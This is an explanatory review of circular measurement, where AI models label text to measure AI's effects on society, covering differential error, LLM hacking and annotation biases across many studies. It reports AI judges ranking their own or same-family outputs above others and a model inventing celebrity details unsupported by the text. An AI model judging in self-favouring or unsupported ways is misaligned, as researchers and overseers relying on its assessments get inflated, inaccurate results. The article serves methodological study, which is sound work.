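# Circularity when AI systems measure the societal effects of AI systems

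## What does it mean for AI to measure AI's effects on society?

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program that learns from a very large body of text how to produce more of it). Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) asked in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* whether ChatGPT's release made debate on Reddit's largest political forum more or less hostile. They used software to score the hostility of 6.9 million posts and comments, and by those scores the debate grew more civil.

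Policy articles cite such findings. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, written by Metaxa and Engler (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, mentions the Reddit result alongside a March 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. Many people want to know how AI affects public debate, but there is far too much text for researchers to read themselves. They use software to read it, and increasingly that software is also AI. If the AI being studied and the AI measuring it share an error, that error can create a false finding or hide a real one while the numbers look normal.

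### From a question to a number

Hostility is a *construct*, the abstract quality a label is meant to capture. Researchers cannot count it directly, so they first have to decide what it covers, including whether sarcasm counts, or an insult aimed at a politician who will never read it. The *codebook* contains the written definitions and rules for these decisions. *Annotation*, or labelling, means assigning each text a category or score under those rules.

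People often do this work. A *model annotator* is a language model or other trained classifier that assigns the labels instead. A language model gets its rules from a prompt, which may contain the whole codebook or almost none of it. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) quotes a published prompt that asks whether a post is offensive without defining "offensive", so the model has to supply the definition. Detoxify, the classifier that Wang and colleagues used for toxicity, takes no instructions. It learned from comments that human raters had scored, and it predicts what share of raters would call a new comment toxic.

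Researchers turn labels into findings by comparing periods (before and after ChatGPT's release) or groups (people who use a chatbot and people who don't). Suppose an annotator marks 20 percent of comments as hostile before the release and 15 percent after. The annotator's errors carry over into the resulting five-point drop. Two rates describe those errors: *sensitivity*, the share of true cases the annotator catches, and *specificity*, the share of non-cases it correctly leaves unmarked. If either rate differs between the groups or periods, the study has *differential error*. One cause is *annotation drift*, in which the annotator changes over time and labels the same text differently, for instance when a company updates its model halfway through a project.

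Estimating these rates requires *reference labels* to check against, usually from human coders. Ideally, these labels cover a *validation sample*, a subset of the data that researchers draw with known probabilities and give to humans to label, so that the error rates in the sample can be used to estimate those in the rest of the data.

### Three places for AI in one study

In a study, AI can be the subject, the instrument that labels the data, or the standard researchers use to check the labels. *Circular measurement* means measuring an effect of AI with an instrument, or checking the result against a standard, that is likely to share the errors of the AI being studied. A historian who uses a language model to sort nineteenth-century letters may get some wrong labels, but the measurement isn't circular because AI didn't write the letters.

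The Reddit study is a mild case by that definition, because it studies ChatGPT using Detoxify, a smaller, older kind of model based on human ratings. But such tools are becoming scarcer. Perspective, the Google service used for most earlier measurements of online toxicity, closes at the end of 2026, and Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, expects large language models to make future measurements.

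Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come much closer to full circularity. They studied how often Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, risks distorting its users' beliefs or taking over decisions that rest on their values. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations from a set of 1.5 million Claude conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for severity. Claude was both the subject and the instrument, and human labels on a separate evaluation set served as the standard.

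AI's use as the standard is easier to miss because papers tend to report it in an appendix. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) used AI models to find medical messages in two collections of chatbot conversations. To check the models, the author labelled 150 messages by hand in one collection, and Claude, which was also the project's coding assistant, assigned the 400 reference labels in the other. The models' precision, the share of messages they marked as medical that the reference labels confirmed, was 0.75 against the author's labels and 0.70 against Claude's. Only the 0.75 measures how far the models agree with a person.

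A less obvious version appears in *Clio* (2024), which describes the tool that Sharma and colleagues later used to group conversations without exposing them. The developers tested it on 19,476 synthetic chat transcripts, and it recovered the topics with 94 percent accuracy. They knew the right answers exactly because they had set the topics in advance, but real users may not write as tidily as synthetic ones.

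### Four degrees of dependence

Dependence is greatest when the same model writes the text and labels it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers with the names removed. For each answer, they subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions closer to the top than the others did. All eight models showed this gap, including those whose answers the panel ranked among the weakest. Showing the names made the gap slightly smaller, so it does not depend on telling a model which answer is its own. The subtraction cannot show which ranking was right, because it only measures how far a model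 departs from the other seven, which could share the same error.

Circularity is less direct when the labels come from a different model in the same *model family*, meaning models from one developer or built on one base model. The Claude study is mostly of this kind, since Opus did the rating and about 60 percent of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect by testing four families of freely downloadable models and never having a model judge its own output. Answers from each family got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from the other judges. Familiarity may explain much of this gap. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, and the family effect shrank by 61 percent once the analysis accounted for predictability.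 Awuni and colleagues present this result as a description, not as proof of a cause.

The bias can also extend to text from models trained on the judge's output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had large models write training material for small "student" models and then judge what the students produced. Their score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as the judges, the score was 23.6 percent when the same model wrote the training material and did the judging. It fell to 8.9 and then 2.8 percent as the model that wrote the material and the judge became more distantly related. A Reddit comment drafted in ChatGPT and then reworked by hand may carry similar traces of the model.

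A natural response to this circularity is *cross-family labelling*, where a model from a different family labels or rechecks the data. The labels may still not be independent if both families learned from similar text, a caution that *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) raises about AI-written feedback for students. The risk is *correlated errors*, mistakes that two annotators make on the same items more often than chance would produce. Adding more judges does not correct a bias they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when model judges and people rated the same samples of models' behaviour. The judges' ratings agreed with what each model had reported about itself, but the human ratings did not.

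In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama, which come from different companies, label 200 excerpts from New Yorkers' conversations about COVID vaccination. They compared the labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive labels that are correct. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against the majority vote of five human annotators, but the two models scored 0.62 against each other. Some of that difference could be noise in the human labels, since the annotators often disagreed with each other, but agreement between two models is clearly weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers.

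One study can involve more than one degree of circularity. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini labelled persuasion techniques in messages written by GPT models and by Google's Gemini models, so the annotator was related to only some of the models whose messages it labelled. If that relationship affects the labels, the errors will differ between the two families and distort any comparison of their messages. As a sensible check, two people reviewed the labels on 25 messages from each family without knowing which model had written each message.

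The remaining degree of circularity is harder to see because human coders supply the reference labels but have relied on AI to produce them. Schroeder and colleagues tested the effect of this reliance by showing some annotators GPT-4's suggested labels, which they were free to reject. Without suggestions, the human majority agreed with 40 percent of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, it agreed with 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the screen presented them. GPT-4's F1 score, measured against the assisted humans, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels had not changed. The suggestions also changed the findings. The unassisted annotators found 4 excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, and the assisted ones found 19.

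In that experiment, the researchers supplied the suggestions and knew who had seen them, but paid online workers can also use a chatbot unasked. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from such workers, and 44 had noticed AI-written responses. The paper also cites a study in which 34 percent of participants on Prolific, a popular recruitment site, admitted to using language models for open-ended questions. These figures are for written answers and are not estimates of AI use in labelling. AI use in labelling may be harder to police, because the surveyed researchers mostly spotted it by prose style or suspiciously fast work, and a worker who selects a label such as "hostile" leaves no prose to examine.

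### Why a circular answer can still be right

A model that rates its own text highly may have written good text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes this objection to the usual way of measuring self-preference, and proposes comparing the model's scores with outside judgements of quality. Models also do not always favour text from their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three model families for this bias and found it in none of them, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage when GPT and Gemini judges scored work from their own families. Together with the results of Ansari and Awuni, these findings suggest that the size of the problem depends on the task and the models, and has to be measured each time.

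Circularity weakens the evidence a study provides. Suppose an annotator scores chatbot-assisted comments as less hostile than others. The strength of this evidence depends on the probability of getting that result if the comments really are less hostile, divided by the probability of getting it if they are not. With an independent and fairly accurate annotator, the ratio might be 0.9 to 0.1, so the result would be strong evidence. But if the annotator gives low hostility scores to smooth, chatbot-like phrasing regardless of what the comments say, the result would appear in almost any case, and the ratio might be 0.9 to 0.8. The comments may still be less hostile, but the study gives little reason to think so until something independent checks the result.

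Research on search engines provides an example of this circularity. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) warned that if one model both retrieved documents and judged their relevance, its scores would be inflated, perhaps to perfection. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on systems entered in a 2024 retrieval competition. It used a language-model relevance scorer called Umbrela to re-sort each system's results, then graded the new rankings by both Umbrela's labels and human ones. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by Umbrela's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human labels. Only the comparison with human labels showed that re-sorting had improved the results and that Umbrela's labels greatly overstated the improvement.

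### Why researchers use model annotators anyway

Researchers use AI to measure AI's effects mostly because of the volume of text. At ten seconds a comment, one person would need about 19,000 hours to read the Reddit collection once, or more than nine years of full-time work, and good practice calls for several readers. *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes human annotation as labour-intensive and costly, and presents automating it as the main attraction of these models. Having people review a model's suggestions may not save any time. Schroeder's annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt unaided and 66 seconds or more with suggestions, although they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were.

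The labels are also often good. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) lists several studies in which language models matched or beat paid online workers on labelling tasks. Accuracy can vary widely between categories in the same codebook, though. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, used a model to sort them into asking, doing and expressing. Overall agreement with 194 hand-labelled conversations was substantial, with F1 scores of 0.84 for asking and 0.77 for doing. The model caught 78 percent of the true cases of expressing, but only 35 percent of the conversations it labelled as expressing were correct. A count of expressing conversations based on these labels would be more than twice the true number.

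Finally, some text is too private for researchers to read. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes. Sharma and colleagues did not look at any user's data without permission. Models rated the conversations and summarized groups of similar ones, and the researchers worked from the ratings and summaries. Without a model to annotate material like this, researchers often could not realistically study it at all. The same privacy protection also prevents outside researchers from drawing their own sample of the conversations and relabelling it.

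## How does a labelling error become a false finding?

A study of toxic comments usually reports the share that its annotator marked as toxic. That share contains the toxic comments the annotator caught plus the harmless ones it marked by mistake. If *prevalence* is the share of texts that truly belong to a category, then:

measured prevalence = (true prevalence × sensitivity) + (share of non-cases × (1 − specificity))

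Suppose an annotator with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 labels 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic. It marks 80 of the toxic comments and 18 of the 900 harmless ones, so measured prevalence is 9.8 percent. This is close to the true 10 percent only because the 20 misses and 18 false alarms nearly cancel out. The errors don't cancel out when the category is rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, the same annotator would mark 8 of them and about 20 harmless ones, so measured prevalence would be 2.8 percent instead of 1 percent.

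### Equal errors usually shrink a difference

In a comparison, what matters is how errors affect the difference. When sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's formula from the other's gives:

measured difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the annotator above, the multiplier is 0.78, so a true fall in toxicity from 20 to 15 percent would appear as a fall from 17.6 to 13.7 percent, or 3.9 points instead of 5. If there is no true difference, the expected measured difference is also zero. The direction reverses only if the multiplier is negative, which happens when the annotator labels a higher share of harmless comments than of toxic comments as toxic, perhaps because a prompt swapped the two labels.

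Shrinking a difference can still hide a real effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large when nothing has changed, is below 0.05. With 600 comments in each period, a five-point fall would typically give a p-value of about 0.02. The 3.9-point fall would give about 0.06, so the researchers would report no significant change.

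### Unequal errors can create or reverse one

Suppose people start writing 30 percent of posts with AI's help, and this has no effect on toxicity, which stays at 10 percent in both human and AI-assisted posts. The annotator's specificity stays at 0.98 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.80 on human text and 0.50 on AI-assisted text, perhaps because smoother phrasing makes toxicity harder to spot. These numbers are made up, but the arithmetic applies to any study with this pattern of errors.

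- Before: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 9.8 percent.
- After: average sensitivity is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.71, so measured toxicity is 0.10 × 0.71 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 8.9 percent.

Measured toxicity has fallen by 0.9 points, about 9 percent of its earlier level, although true toxicity hasn't changed. The annotator would give any post the same label in both periods. The change in the mix of posts alone produced differential error between the periods.

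The same weakness could hide a real increase. If true toxicity had risen from 10 to 11.3 percent, measured toxicity would have stayed at 9.8 percent. If true toxicity had risen only to 11 percent, the study would have reported a fall from 9.8 to 9.6 percent.

The problem would barely show up in a check of overall accuracy. The share of posts with the correct label falls only from 96.2 to 95.3 percent, because nine posts in ten are harmless and the annotator labels those as accurately as before. Because there are so many harmless posts, small changes in specificity also have a large effect on the result. If specificity on AI-assisted posts had dropped from 0.98 to about 0.95, the extra false alarms would have offset the whole 30-point loss of sensitivity, and the study would have correctly found no change, but only by luck.

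Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a medical version of this problem in *Benchmark Illusion*. In their example, researchers use AI to read 10,000 patient records and find out whether a new antibiotic causes a side effect. The drug's true effect is 1.0 on the scale of a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. The table shows what the researchers would find with each of three simulated annotators.

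| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (truth: 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in untreated | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in untreated | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator came closest to the truth. The other two had almost identical accuracy, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

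Yang and Wang then swapped annotators in two published studies. One was a randomized trial of a literacy programme in American primary schools, where trained raters' scores of the children's essays had shown an effect of 0.44. Eight language models scored the same essays, and their estimates were all smaller, from 0.19 to 0.35. Random noise probably does not explain the whole gap, because the estimate nearest to 0.44 did not come from the model whose scores tracked the human ones most closely. That model, gpt-oss-120B, had a correlation of 0.73 with the human raters but produced a fairly modest effect. The largest estimate came from Gemma-3-27B, whose correlation was 0.65.

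The other study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it links them to bad news. Labels from paid online workers had shown that it does, by about 24 percentage points. Labels from some of the eight models reproduced this gap, but labels from two models showed officials appearing more often with bad news. Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B, whose labels gave gaps in opposite directions, disagreed on half of the news fragments. The reanalysis shows that the answer depended on which model did the labelling, but it doesn't show which answer is right, because the online workers' labels may also contain errors.

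### More data and more models can confirm the error

A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty that comes from studying a sample of posts instead of all of them. The usual calculation treats the labels as correct. In the toxicity example with 1,000 posts in each period, the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 1.7, which includes the true answer of no change. With 10,000 posts, it runs from a fall of 1.7 points to a fall of 0.1, so the true answer is already outside it. With a million, it narrows to between 0.98 and 0.82 points, centred on a false fall of 0.9. The Reddit collection in the ChatGPT study has millions of posts and comments, enough for even a tiny difference in error rates to look like a solid result.

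A second model that loses the same amount of sensitivity on AI-assisted text would also show a false fall from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, even if it missed different posts. Correlated errors would make the two models agree post by post, but they aren't needed for the models to agree on the trend.

Using the majority label from several models can make the false fall larger. Suppose three such models err independently on each post. Sensitivity rises to about 0.90 on human text but stays at 0.50 on AI-assisted text, because if each model misses half the cases, the majority does too. The false fall therefore grows from 0.9 to 1.2 points.

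Voting can also reduce the variation in labels caused by prompt wording. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, gave models prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Labels varied substantially on a task that called for interpretation and were steadier on one that relied on factual knowledge. Taking the majority label across prompts made the results easier to reproduce. Hostility and toxicity are matters of interpretation, so researchers who measure them have good reason to try several wordings. However, voting would not remove a bias common to all the wordings.

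Researchers cannot tell from the measured numbers alone whether this has happened. A reading of 8.9 percent could equally mean that toxicity is unchanged and the annotator is weaker, or that toxicity has fallen to 8.8 percent and the annotator is unchanged. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue more generally that researchers in economics cannot assess how large the errors are or what pattern they follow without a validation sample. In examples from finance and political economy, they found that changing the model or rephrasing the prompt could change an estimate's size, sign and statistical significance.

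### How often conclusions go wrong

Worked examples show that a labelling error can produce a false finding, but not how often. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test so far. "LLM hacking" means reaching a wrong conclusion because of choices such as which model or prompt to use. The term is modelled on "p-hacking", where researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result, but LLM hacking also includes honest mistakes.

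They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 existing datasets, covering subjects such as political ideology, misinformation and humour. Each task came with reference labels, mostly from human annotators. Eighteen models labelled the texts using at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. In one task, the models labelled sentences in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. A natural hypothesis for this task is that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, the researchers ran the same regression with the reference labels and with a model's labels, and checked whether the conclusions matched.

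They counted four kinds of error:

- **Type I:** the model's labels show a significant difference where the reference labels show none.
- **Type II:** the model's labels show no significant difference where the reference labels show one.
- **Type S:** both sets of labels show a significant difference, but in opposite directions.
- **Type M:** both show a significant difference in the same direction, but its size is wrong.

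| Annotator | Overall risk | Type I | Type II | Type S | Type M (average error in size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% | 41% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% | n/a |

Conclusions were wrong in about 31 percent of cases for the best models and about half for the smallest, which did little better than random labels. This overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, and it excludes errors in the estimated size of a difference. It is therefore the chance of a wrong conclusion when half of the hypotheses tested are true, not an estimate of how many published findings are false.

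The Type I column is the most relevant to false claims about AI. Errors that were equally common in both groups would rarely create a difference where none existed. Random labels did so only 8 percent of the time, while each of the 18 models did so 26 to 33 percent of the time. Differential error is the natural explanation. Larger models missed and reversed fewer real differences, but GPT-4o reported false differences about as often as the smallest Llama model did.

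These comparisons involved ordinary groups, such as political parties or texts with and without a certain keyword. In a before-and-after study of AI, the writing itself may change between the groups, which is another possible cause of different error rates.

#### What predicted a wrong conclusion

More accurate labels generally led to fewer wrong conclusions, but the relationship was loose, with correlations between accuracy and risk ranging from −0.46 to almost zero across tasks. In one task that used essays, some model and prompt combinations had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Baumann and colleagues also compared the models with simulated annotators that made random errors at the same F1 score, and the real models did worse for several models and tasks. This fits Yang and Wang's simulation, where the pattern of errors mattered more than their number.

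Prompt wording had very little predictable effect. Whether a prompt was detailed or brief, or included examples, accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation that the researchers could explain. That analysis may understate the benefit of a good prompt, because better prompts raise accuracy, which it counted separately. Although the average effect is small, rewording a prompt can still change an individual result from significant to not significant, or the reverse, and no one can predict which.

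That unpredictability makes deliberate abuse easy. A researcher free to choose among the study's combinations of model and prompt could have produced a false significant difference for 94 percent of the hypotheses where none existed. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98 percent of cases and at least one reversed it in 68 percent. Even when limited to the seven best models, the researcher could have produced a false positive in about 70 percent of cases. A reader who saw only the final prompt could not tell that it had been chosen for its result.

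Errors were less common when effects were larger. They were most common when the p-value was close to 0.05, where the rate of false positives approached 70 percent. They remained fairly common further from the threshold, so a very small p-value did not prove that a result was sound. Some errors near the threshold are less serious than they sound. If the p-value is 0.04 with one set of labels and 0.06 with the other, the conclusion counts as changed even though the two estimates may be nearly identical. Baumann and colleagues also checked whether uncertainty in the reference results affected their risk estimates, which stayed largely stable.

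They found no significant link between how well human annotators agreed on a task and how often models led to wrong conclusions on it. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because they had already removed texts on which the annotators disagreed. Most of the tasks they compared therefore had perfect or nearly perfect agreement, which left little variation in which a link could appear. The result is still a useful warning that a task on which people easily agree can be risky for a model.

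Baumann and colleagues' review of earlier research suggests that many social scientists had not been looking for this problem. Of 93 papers that tested models as annotators or gave advice on using them, 85 recommended using them, at least under some conditions. More than half of those 85 ignored validation. The team also tested whether human labels could repair the results, with mixed success.

All 18 models, which include GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, are older and far less capable than those of 2026. The 31 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for a study done today. In the experiment, improvements slowed as models grew. Moving from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) cut the Llama models' risk by almost 14 points, while moving from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by only 5. But models have also improved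 since then in ways other than size.

### Relabelling 14 political science papers

Most of Baumann's hypotheses were ones that researchers might plausibly test. In *Data annotation with large language models* (2025), Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu instead retested published findings from leading political science journals. They had 15 models relabel the texts behind 14 papers, then reran the original analyses.

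Yang (2025) wrote in an online summary of the results that estimates varied greatly from model to model and often changed the original conclusions, but gave no percentages. The figure of 37 percent comes from a reader's notes on the paper, *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*. In the notes, a conclusion counts as changed if the estimate's sign or significance differed from the original. The percentage is of estimates, so it doesn't mean that 37 percent of the papers were wrong. According to the notes, the standard deviation of the estimates, a measure of their spread, was 1.9 times their mean. Because the 37 percent figure is secondhand, it deserves less weight than the overall pattern, which Yang's own account supports.

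The same reader's page on the paper, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025)*, gives the agreement figures as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha can be low even when annotators give the same label to most texts, because two annotators who almost always choose "no" will often agree by chance. Agreement between the models and the original labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, and between pairs of models from 0.16 to 0.69. All of these figures are below 0.8, a common standard for reliable labels.

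Those numbers don't isolate the models' mistakes, because the original labels, some assigned by people and others by older trained classifiers, could also be wrong. Even so, a published result is in doubt if it depends on the annotator and no one knows which annotator to believe. Yang also found that adding a few labelled examples to the prompt helped only marginally and that changing the prompt's format had a small effect. Baumann and colleagues found much the same with their own prompts.

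### Newer models and disputed labels

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, give a more favourable picture of recent models. They chose 14 political science studies and took 100 texts from each. Thirteen models labelled the texts, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both released in 2026. The researchers, three doctoral students in political science, labelled the same texts under the same codebooks without conferring.

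On the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the humans' average was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. Low agreement with a human label is therefore weak evidence that a model has made a mistake, because another careful person might also have disagreed with that label. The models' low agreement with the original labels in the earlier 14-paper reanalysis also looks like weaker evidence of model error.

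The same texts were also difficult for both models and people. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the third human an average of 89 percent of the time when the other two humans agreed about a text, and 66 percent when they disagreed. Baumann and colleagues could not have seen this pattern because they removed the disputed texts before they began.

The problem was often the codebook. One task asked whether a text discussed the domestic politics of a rival country, and agreement among the three humans was only 0.27. After the codebook was rewritten with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, their agreement rose to 0.64, and agreement with most of the recent models also rose. Some "wrong" conclusions in the earlier studies may similarly have arisen because the model and the original annotators interpreted a vague rule in different but reasonable ways.

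But Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement, and did not test whether the original papers' findings held up under the new labels. An annotator can agree with people as often as people agree with each other and still have differential error. The annotator in the toxicity example was more than 95 percent accurate and still produced a false trend. Ambiguity can itself cause differential error. Suppose AI help turns open insults into polite contempt, so that more posts are borderline, and the model tends to label borderline posts as not toxic. Measured toxicity would fall even if no single label was clearly wrong.

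Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range in these situations. The lower end is the rate if none of the ambiguous texts are cases, and the upper end is the rate if all of them are, so the width of the range equals the share of ambiguous texts. This is a demanding standard for the toxicity example, because if only one post in a hundred were ambiguous, the range for each period would be a full percentage point wide, which is more than the 0.9-point fall.

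## Which mistakes do model annotators make systematically?

The toxicity example assumed an annotator that misses more toxic posts once AI has smoothed the wording. Researchers have found several kinds of systematic error in real annotators. Some make a category look rarer or more common across a whole dataset. Others depend on a name in the text, on who is speaking, or on whether AI wrote the text. Errors that depend on AI authorship are the biggest threat to studies of AI's effects, and the evidence on them has the largest gaps.

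### Some models avoid harsh labels and others overuse them

People often adjust their survey answers towards what others would approve of, which survey researchers call social-desirability bias. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) looked for a similar pattern in three small open models, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters. The models labelled tweets that already had human labels for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion and three other categories. Of the four prompts Kotte tried, one gave only the task, one added a reminder about safety and fairness, one described the model as a labelling function, and one let the model reason before answering.

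Human annotators labeled 67.5 percent of the 280 abortion tweets as against abortion. With only the task in the prompt, Mistral and Qwen2.5 each labeled 43.9 percent that way, and Zephyr labeled 27.9 percent. All three overused "none", the label for tweets that take no side. No prompt brought the share up to the human figure. The closest was 53.9 percent, from Mistral with reasoning, while a safety reminder lowered Mistral's share to 37.1 percent.

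On hate speech, the models failed in opposite directions:

| Annotator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 43.0% |
| Zephyr | 0.68 | 0.76 | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 0.95 | 0.40 | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 70.6% |

Training a model to be inoffensive could plausibly cause either failure, because the model may learn to withhold harsh labels or to apply them to any borderline case. Kotte's comparison cannot confirm this, because the three models also differ in base model and training data.

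Zephyr's total matches the human total exactly, but only because its misses and false alarms cancel out when the true share of hate speech is 43 percent. If that share fell to 33 percent, the same error rates would produce an estimate of 38.6 percent. A researcher who had checked only the original total would trust the labels and miss more than half of the fall.

In a study of polarization, a model that overuses "none" would make public opinion look more moderate than it is. If AI help also made posts milder in tone without changing anyone's position, the model would probably label more of them "none", and researchers would wrongly conclude that AI had reduced polarization. For hate speech, the direction of the error depends on the model. A team that switched from Zephyr to Mistral halfway through a study would see the share of tweets labeled as hate speech jump from 43 to 75 percent with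 no change in the tweets. All three models are far weaker than those of 2026, so newer models may not make errors this large.

### A name can change the label

In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) repeated an experiment that had shown human coders reacting to party names. They used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Each statement came in five versions, one without a party and four that differed only in the party named. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3 labelled every version as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration.

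Naming the far-right Freedom Party made the models 17.2 percentage points more likely to choose a "negative" label than naming no party, and naming the Greens made them 13.9 points more likely to choose a "positive" one. The models also reacted to the two centrist parties, while the human coders had reacted only to the Freedom Party and the Greens. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect.

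A party name can be fair evidence of what a statement means, since a promise of an "objective" immigration policy may mean something different from the Freedom Party than from the Greens. Whether the shift is an error therefore depends on whether the codebook defines labels by what the author meant or only by what the statement expresses. Either way, the shift can distort a study of AI if AI changes how often texts name parties. If an editing tool tends to drop party names, for example, the same positions will look less extreme after people adopt it. Validation can miss this distortion because agreement with human coders on one party's texts is a poor guide to agreement on another's. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.68 on statements carrying the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 on those carrying the Freedom Party's.

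Models can also make errors when a text contains a famous person's name, because they fill gaps in the text from memory. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested this with short texts about ordinary people, giving the characters either the name of one of 995 public figures or a less famous name. Three commercial models then had to label each character's occupation, age, country and gender using only the text.

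When the text contradicted the facts about the celebrity, no model ever gave the remembered answer. When the text contained no relevant information, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percent of the time, their age bracket 14.9 percent and their country 6.8 percent. It never gave these details when the text used an unrelated made-up name. For example, it labeled Sheryl Crow's occupation "entertainment" based on a text saying only that she likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered that they could not determine any of the three.

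About 98.6 percent of GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported labels were true of the celebrity, so checking them against the facts would miss nearly all of these errors. In a study of whether chatbots' news answers tell readers what office a politician holds, an annotator that can already name the office may mark it as present when the answer omits it. The study would then overstate how informative the chatbots are.

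The wording of the instructions can make this error more common. Remembered occupations became 8.7 points more common when the prompt warned that inaccurate annotators would be removed, and 12.4 points more common when it promised a bonus for specific answers. Replacing names with a placeholder eliminated the error, as did a one-sentence reminder that the character only shares a name with someone famous. But the reminder also cut GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9 to 77.7 percent in texts where the pronouns made the gender clear.

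### Errors can depend on who is speaking

In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) studied interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi neighbours about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews. The researchers compared those codes with labels from ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2, then used regression to test whether refugee status, education or the child's gender predicted the models' mistakes, which they should not if the mistakes were random.

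When ChatGPT and sociologists labelled the same material, ChatGPT's errors differed systematically between groups of families on many of the 19 codes. The sociologists' labels showed low educational ambitions more often among refugees than among their neighbours, while ChatGPT's showed no significant difference. ChatGPT's labels also suggested that parents were more likely to have low ambitions for sons, a pattern absent from the sociologists' labels. Small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels showed this kind of bias on only one code.

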